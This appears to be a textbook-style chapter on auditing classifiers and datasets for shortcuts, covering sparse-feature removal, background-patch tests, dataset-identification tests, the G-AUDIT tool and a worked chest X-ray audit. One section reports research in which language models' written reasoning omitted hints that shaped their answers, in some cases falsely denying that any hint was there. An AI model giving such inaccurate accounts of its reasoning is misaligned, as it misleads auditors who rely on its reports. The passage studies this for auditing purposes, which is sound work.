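Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a shortcut from a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Correction methods such as Group DRO need at least a few examples that break the pattern, and this training set had none.

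The procedure, which the researchers call SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the final classifier on the same training data.

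The first step produced 67 features. For each one, the person saw the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words that became more or less likely when it was removed. The person judged one feature irrelevant because it responded to words about women in biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, and kept another because it responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In all, the person judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

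The researchers tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, and 50% would mean it no longer depended on gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
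| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features changed what the classifier did, which is much stronger evidence than a map that highlights the right word. Accuracy on professions was the same, 88.5%, when the researchers instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender, so the person's judgement worked as well as that method. They also tried the exercise with neurons, but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons represented. In a separate survey, machine-learning researchers rated the most influential features in this task 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and the corresponding neurons 36.0.

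Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. A TCAV user would have to think of gender beforehand, but a SHIFT user can find it in the list of features. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut, and it was easy to recognise. Most of the listed features concerned gender, and many were simply pronouns or names, which obviously should not determine whether someone is classified as a nurse. An inspector might not recognise a subtler clue, such as a difference in writing style between two websites that supplied the biographies. The features also fail to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut in that remainder would not be on the list.

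### Later tests of feature removal

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two Gemma 2 models. They also tried two simpler methods. Concept bottleneck probing compares each biography with words related to the professions, such as "hospital" and "faculty", and gives the classifier only those similarities. The other method trains a classifier on a small number of the autoencoder's features. The table shows accuracy for the worst group.

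| Classifier | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Features removed | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Small number of features | 87.5% | 91.0% |

Removing the features was no longer enough. It made the answers nearly independent of gender, but it also seems to have damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions, which retraining restored. After retraining, SHIFT was about as good as the two simpler methods. Concept bottleneck probing doesn't require knowing the shortcut either, only which words belong to the task. On these models, SHIFT is therefore more useful for showing a person what the classifier was using than for producing a better classifier.

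Yin and colleagues also found that they could choose the features faster by fitting a linear model that predicts the label from them. On the larger model, this took 107 seconds instead of 908, with similar accuracy. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to interpret the features.

Other researchers automated the person's part. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which a language model judges the features, and another that selects the features that best predict gender. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a score based on this idea. An autoencoder scores high if removing the selected features makes a biased classifier more accurate. Selecting features by how well they predict gender requires knowing the shortcut, so this version doesn't test whether SHIFT can find an unknown one.

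*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the score is also a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. Chanin created artificial activations from known features, which made it possible to build a perfect autoencoder and compare it with 35 trained ones. Eleven of the trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. When the test removed 500 features instead of 10, better autoencoders tended to score worse (correlation −0.64).

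Chanin criticises the automated score, not a person's judgement. But the criticism suggests that successfully removing a bias is weak evidence that the features correspond to the network's real components. Chanin also cites research in which only about 30% of the features recurred when researchers retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start. Someone who repeated the inspection might therefore have to judge a substantially different list of features.

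Removing features can also have side effects. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), removing the features with the highest attribution reduced a language model's demographic bias for some occupations but increased it for others.

### Explanations that language models write themselves

The reasoning a language model writes before it answers can also serve as an explanation, but it can leave out a shortcut the model used. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models several solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always "(A)", followed by a new question. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned it.

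As with the tags on X-rays, a changed answer shows that the pattern mattered, whatever the reasoning says.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that newer models that write long chains of reasoning also systematically leave out such influences. It cites cases in which a model used a hint in the question to choose its answer but wrote that it saw none. A false denial is worse for an auditor than an omission, because an auditor who asks the model directly about hints gets a false answer.

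Researchers disagree about what it means when written reasoning omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful. This is possible in principle, since an explanation can describe some of the real steps correctly and leave out others.

But someone looking for a shortcut needs to know about the third reason. A hint mentioned in the reasoning is a useful warning, which the auditor can check by removing the hint. The auditor still has to test for the hint even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. For the "(A)" pattern, the auditor can shuffle the answers in the solved examples and see whether the model's choice changes.

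## Testing a dataset by its backgrounds and other partial inputs

An auditor can look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains the intended model on it. One way is a partial-input test, like the ones in which a classifier received only the second sentence of each pair. For photographs, the natural part to try is a piece of the background.

### Patches too small to show the object

In *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, Model and Shamir (2015) cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the centre of every image in nine collections that researchers used to compare object-recognition programs. A person can't name the object from a patch this small. The classifier computed 2,885 numbers describing each patch's textures, edges, brightness and other properties, then used the most informative 15% to compare each test patch with the training patches. The table shows the average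 accuracy over 20 random splits into training and test images.

| Collection | Chance | Accuracy from patches |
|---|---|---|
| COIL-20 | 5% | 81.1% |
| COIL-100 | 1% | 70.6% |
| NEC Animals | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Fifteen Scenes | 6.7% | 27.5% |
| MSRCORID | 5% | 21.6% |
| PASCAL | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| SUN2012 | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| Caltech 101 | 1% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 0.69% |

The classifier beat chance on all nine datasets. It did best on the first three, whose creators photographed the objects under controlled conditions instead of collecting pictures from many sources.

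A patch from the centre often shows part of the object, though, so these scores don't all come from artifacts. COIL-20, for example, has 72 views of each object, taken 5 degrees apart on a turntable. A random 60 were used for training and the other 12 for testing, so about 98% of the test views had a training view only 5 degrees away. A patch from the side of a cup could then match an almost identical training patch of the same cup.

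NEC Animals allowed a cleaner test because its images still had their plain, standardised background. Patches from the bottom right corner contained no part of the object and looked alike, but the classifier again got 33.7% right. With corner areas of 200 by 200 pixels, it got 45.5% right.

For four of the other collections, Model and Shamir checked whether the patches contained general information about the objects. They trained the classifier to tell cars from animals using patches from one collection and tested it on patches from another. It was right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 63% to 73% when it was trained and tested on the same collection. Whatever distinguished the patches of cars from those of animals was therefore specific to each collection.

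Model and Shamir think the main cause in controlled collections is that photographers finish one object before starting the next. The lighting may change slightly between sessions, or the camera's sensor may warm up, leaving a faint signature in each object's images. Photographing the objects in random order would break the link between signature and object. Photographing the training and test images in separate sessions would stop the signatures from inflating the test score, though it would not remove them.

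The same test works on faces and medical images. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets for testing the efficacy of deep convolutional neural networks*, trained neural networks on background patches. On Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset, the networks identified the person from patches containing no part of the face 87.8% of the time, where chance is 3.57%. On Kvasir, a dataset of images from inside the digestive tract, they classified 30.75% of images correctly from a corner patch, where chance is 12.5%. Model and Shamir describe an experiment with recorded speech, in which a second of silence from the start of each recording was enough to classify the speaker's accent with very high accuracy.

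### Image transforms for data without a blank background

Some images have no part that is certainly irrelevant. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) therefore alter the whole image, looking for changes that damage its visible content more than they damage the traces left by recording it. If a network trained and tested on the altered images does at least as well as before, they take this as a warning that such traces may explain its accuracy.

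Two of the alterations proved useful. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 5 by 5 square around it, which removes speckle but keeps edges. A wavelet transform separates coarse structure from fine detail at each place in the image. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, takes averages and differences of neighbouring pixels. For pixels of 100 and 104, these are 102 and 4, apart from a scaling factor. The transform therefore records a faint, regular difference between neighbours, which is hard to see in the original, as a separate value.

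The researchers tested six datasets this way. The first two in the table contain photographs from many sources, the next three come from controlled settings or have known artifacts, and the last is a mixture.

| Collection | Original | Wavelet | Median filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 59% | 50% | 55% | 49.5% |
| Natural Images | 85% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CT scans | 70% | 69% | 69% | 70.5% |
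| COIL-20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Caltech 20 | 36.6% | 35% | 39% | 36% |

Accuracy clearly fell for the first two collections and stayed about the same or rose for the others, as the researchers expected. A third alteration, the Fourier transform, represents an image as a sum of waves. It lowered accuracy on every collection, so it could not distinguish the two kinds of collection.

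The evidence for the method is still thin. The Yale Faces test set was 15% of only 165 images, so the rise from 70% to 80% amounts to two or three faces. Accuracy on COIL-20 was already 100%, so it could not rise. A network might also keep its accuracy because the objects have large, simple shapes that survive filtering. Erukude and colleagues recommend background patches wherever a blank background exists, and they warn that a dataset may pass their test and still contain other biases.

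### Recognising which dataset an image came from

Another test is to train a classifier to identify which dataset each image came from, without using the original labels. Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced it in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* as a game called "Name That Dataset". They used 12 datasets, so random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks and much larger collections, which their creators had meant to be diverse. A network identified which of three collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Across all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, accuracy was always above 62%, and it was above 80% in 16 cases. Accuracy also rose with the number of training images, so the networks had probably learned general patterns instead of memorising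 individual images.

Some of those patterns are ordinary differences in subject matter. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) report in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* that a collection taken entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr has many landscapes and social occasions, while two collections taken from web pages have more advertisements and infographics. The collection whose creators kept images resembling those in ImageNet has the fewest kinds of object per picture. Success at the game therefore doesn't prove that the images contain hidden traces of a camera or a file format.

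Chest X-rays from different datasets should be harder to tell apart, since they all show the same body part in shades of grey. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. They gave all the files the same format, compression and size, and kept each patient's images together. Then they removed more and more of each image. The table shows a ResNet-50's F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and are almost the same as accuracy here. Chance is 25%.

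| What the network saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| The same, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.7% |
| The same, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8% |
| The same, with all the pixels shuffled | 62.5% |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 99.0% |
| Shapes of the organs, without any tissue | 86.6% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6% |

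Blacking out the corners removed most of the markers and text, but the network still recognised nearly every image. Shuffling the pixels destroys shapes and textures but preserves the distribution of brightness, which was enough for a score of 62.5%. Altering the brightness and texture of the training images in 13 ways reduced the score by only about one point.

Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture are the main clues and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The first conclusion fits the results, but the second is hard to reconcile with the 86.6% and 88.6% that the network reached without any brightness or texture. Organ shapes differ between collections, with each lung taking up over 16% of the average image in the Spanish collection and 12% to 14% in the others. This might be because the patients differ in build, the technicians frame the chest differently, or the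 software that traced the organs behaves differently on each collection.

Cropping X-rays or standardising their brightness is therefore unlikely to hide which collection they came from. As with the pneumonia networks, this matters only if the disease is more common in some collections than in others.

### Utility and detectability

A shortcut must thus predict the label and be detectable by the model in the input. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measures these two properties separately. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The study has appeared in npj Digital Medicine, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026).

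The tool needs a table of *attributes* for the dataset, such as each patient's age or the year of each image. The *utility* of an attribute $A$ is the amount of information it gives about the label $Y$:

$$\text{MI}(A; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Take the hospital tag that was on 90% of the sick patients' images and 10% of the healthy patients'. Before looking at the tag, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.47 bits, so the tag has a utility of 0.53. An attribute that gave the right answer 63% of the time in the same balanced dataset would have a utility of only about 0.05. (G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for agreement by chance.)

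*Detectability* measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image or text, as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into equal parts.
2. Set one part aside and train a network on the others to predict the attribute.
3. Use this network to predict the attribute for the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every example has a prediction $\hat{A}$, then calculate $\text{MI}(A; \hat{A})$.

If sicker patients go to one hospital, a network could predict the hospital by recognising the disease, and the hospital would seem detectable even if it left no trace of its own in the image. When the disease affects the image, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks for sick and healthy patients. It does not separate the data by label when the label depends on the input, because doing so could create a false association. For instance, among patients who died, those without serious injuries are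 more likely to have had a disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the hospital as a whole.

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with labels for malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
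| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width stand out on both measures, although the networks received every image at the same size. These attributes probably indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them.

Drenkow and colleagues estimate how much damage an attribute with a utility of only 0.05 could do. They add an easily detected artificial mark to the images and give it the same utility as the real attribute. After training a network on the marked images, they test it once with the mark matching the label as often as before and once with the mark always on the wrong class. For the skin lesions, the AUROC was about 0.2 lower in the second test. Few clinics would have the pattern completely reversed, so this is close to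 a worst case for one attribute, though several attributes together could do more harm.

They also audited two datasets without images. One has 5,201 passages from medical records, which annotators labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of its three tasks, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model could still be unfair to some groups, since about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women. In the other dataset, which covers 34,386 intensive care patients, some of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether staff took a measurement can depend on how ill the patient seemed or on the hospital's routine.

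*Data AUDIT* (2023) tested an earlier version of the method more strictly. It trained hundreds of networks on datasets with planted artifacts and reported that the screening reliably identified artifacts that were nearly imperceptible.

G-AUDIT can only assess attributes that someone has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* illustrates shortcut learning with a cancer clinic that often placed rulers in its photographs to track tumour growth. But the audit of skin lesions had no column for rulers, so it could have detected them only indirectly, through attributes such as image size, if the clinic with rulers also had its own camera. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that the tool would have found watermarks and chest drains automatically, but someone would have had to record those first too.

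### What a high score means

A successful partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, but a model trained on the full input may still ignore it. A classifier trained on corner patches of X-rays can use only those patches, while one trained on whole X-rays can also use the lungs. For example, the balanced hair colour networks contained plenty of information about gender but didn't rely on it.

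A background can also be legitimate evidence. When a driving system reads speed limit signs, the surroundings help if the number is blurred, because a 120 km/h sign is far more likely beside a motorway than on a village street. Model and Shamir accept that a program may validly use such context, but a blank corner contains none. G-AUDIT also can't separate legitimate evidence from shortcuts, since a real symptom may score high on both utility and detectability. Someone who knows the task has to judge whether the association will hold where the model will be used. If the driving system will also be used in a country with different limits, the motorway becomes a less reliable clue.

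### What a low score can hide

PASCAL had the lowest score relative to chance in the patch test, yet some of its horse photographs have the copyright tag. A patch from the centre could not have included the tag, and even a patch from the corner where it appears might not have raised suspicion. The tag is on about 20% of the images in one of 20 classes, so if the classes were equally large, recognising it would improve overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Results for each class would show the effect more clearly.

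Some shortcuts can't be detected from any single part of the input. If the two marks that reveal an illness only in combination were in different corners, testing either corner alone would find nothing. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built text datasets with shortcuts of this kind in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They also found a milder version in the SNLI sentence pairs. A classifier that saw the second sentence and some trivial patterns from the first solved 15% of the pairs that had counted as "hard" because the second sentence alone was not enough to solve them.

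A test can also miss a shortcut because the classifier is too weak or there are too few images. With 100 balanced test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 5 percentage points, so a shortcut that gave 55% accuracy would look like chance.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Datasets often have several shortcuts, and removing one can make a model worse. Suppose that at one hospital a tag gives the right diagnosis for 90% of patients, the brightness of the image border for 85%, and the visible signs of disease for 80%, with independent errors. The most accurate rule takes a majority vote of the three. When the border and the signs of disease disagree, the tag determines the result, and it matches the border 57% of the time.

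Suppose the developers crop out the tag and train the model again. The border is more reliable than the signs of disease, so the best rule follows the border whenever the two disagree. At a second hospital, nobody uses tags and the border is random. If half of the patients there are sick, the original model is right 65% of the time, because it treats a missing tag as evidence that the patient is healthy but still gives some weight to the signs of disease. The retrained model is right 50% of the time, because it follows the border.

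*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with composite pictures of city and country cars. In the training pictures, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The study found that methods meant to reduce a model's reliance on one of these clues could increase its reliance on the other.

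### A worked audit

*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes an audit of models that predict whether two proteins interact. The audit measured the models' usual performance, tested them on independent data, altered the data or the model to test each suspected bias, and then tried to remove the bias. An audit of X-rays can use the same ideas but start with the data.

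Suppose two hospitals, North and South, want a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs. They have 2,000 X-rays, each from a different patient, and half show fluid. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditors begin by recording how the data was produced, including the scanners, dates, file formats, markers and the people who wrote the labels. They learn that technicians at North place a round metal marker in the corner, while those at South add a letter by software. This takes little effort and gives the auditors something to test in later steps, but it misses whatever the staff have forgotten or never noticed.

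Next they compare the records with the labels. North supplied 650 images with fluid and 350 without, and South supplied 350 with and 650 without. Predicting the label from the hospital alone is therefore correct for 65% of patients, and the hospital attribute has a utility of about 0.07 bits. This step can miss attributes that nobody recorded and pairs of attributes that matter only in combination.

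For the patch test, the auditors cut a small square from a corner of each X-ray and train a classifier on it, dividing the data so that every patch gets a prediction from a classifier that has not seen it. The predictions are right 62% of the time. The standard error for guessing is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2000}} \approx 0.011,$$

so 62% is more than ten standard errors above chance. If there had been several similar X-rays of each patient, the true uncertainty would have been larger.

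The auditors then train the patch classifier to predict the hospital instead, and it is right 90% of the time. If the classifier used only the hospital to predict fluid, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 62%. When the auditors repeat the patch test within each hospital, the patches no longer help predict fluid. If the patches had still helped, the auditors would have needed to look for a second shortcut. The test can't detect clues inside the chest, such as drainage tubes.

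Explanation methods are useful at this point. The auditors train the real classifier on whole X-rays, setting 400 aside for testing, and draw maps with a method that found a planted tag in a dry run. Some maps highlight North's metal marker. This is a reason to test whether the classifier relies on the marker, though the maps may highlight it only because it is bright. If the maps had highlighted only the lungs, the auditors would still have continued the audit, because the patch test had shown that the hospital can be identified from the corners.

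To test the marker, they take the 140 South X-rays in the test set that the classifier labels clear and replace the letter with North's marker. The answer changes to "fluid" for 28 of them (20%). As a control, they replace the letter with an unrelated bright shape of the same size, and only 3 answers change. This test is a version of the spurious score and gives direct evidence that the classifier uses the marker. The method cannot test a difference in texture that nobody knows how to reproduce, and a clumsy edit may change the answer just because it looks strange.

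The auditors also compare the four groups in the test set:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, fluid | 130 | 120 | 92% |
| North, clear | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| South, fluid | 70 | 48 | 69% |
| South, clear | 130 | 118 | 91% |

Accuracy is 84% overall but more than 20 points lower in the groups that break the pattern. Each of these groups has 70 images, which gives its score a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. South's patients with fluid might have milder cases, which would also lower the score but would not explain the effect of moving the marker. This step requires group labels and enough images in each group.

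Finally, they test the classifier on 300 X-rays from a third hospital, half of them with fluid, and it gets 76% right. The 80% average over the four groups is a fairer comparison than 84% because it gives equal weight to the images that break the pattern. The remaining four-point difference could be due to chance. This test can miss a shortcut that exists at all three hospitals, such as drainage tubes.

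Blacking out the markers would be a poor fix because traces of the hospital are probably all over the image, as in the four public collections. The auditors could instead keep 350 images from each group and drop the other 600, or 30% of the data. The hospital would then no longer predict the label, whichever trace of it a network detects. Balancing the groups doesn't remove shortcuts within a hospital, so the auditors would have to retrain the classifier and repeat the audit.

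### Legal duties to examine training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also track where the data came from and consider the setting in which people will use the system. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test, such as testing a model on background patches. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check which dates are in force. In the United States, three of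 the researchers behind G-AUDIT work at the FDA, but their paper presents the tool as a research method, not a condition for device approval.
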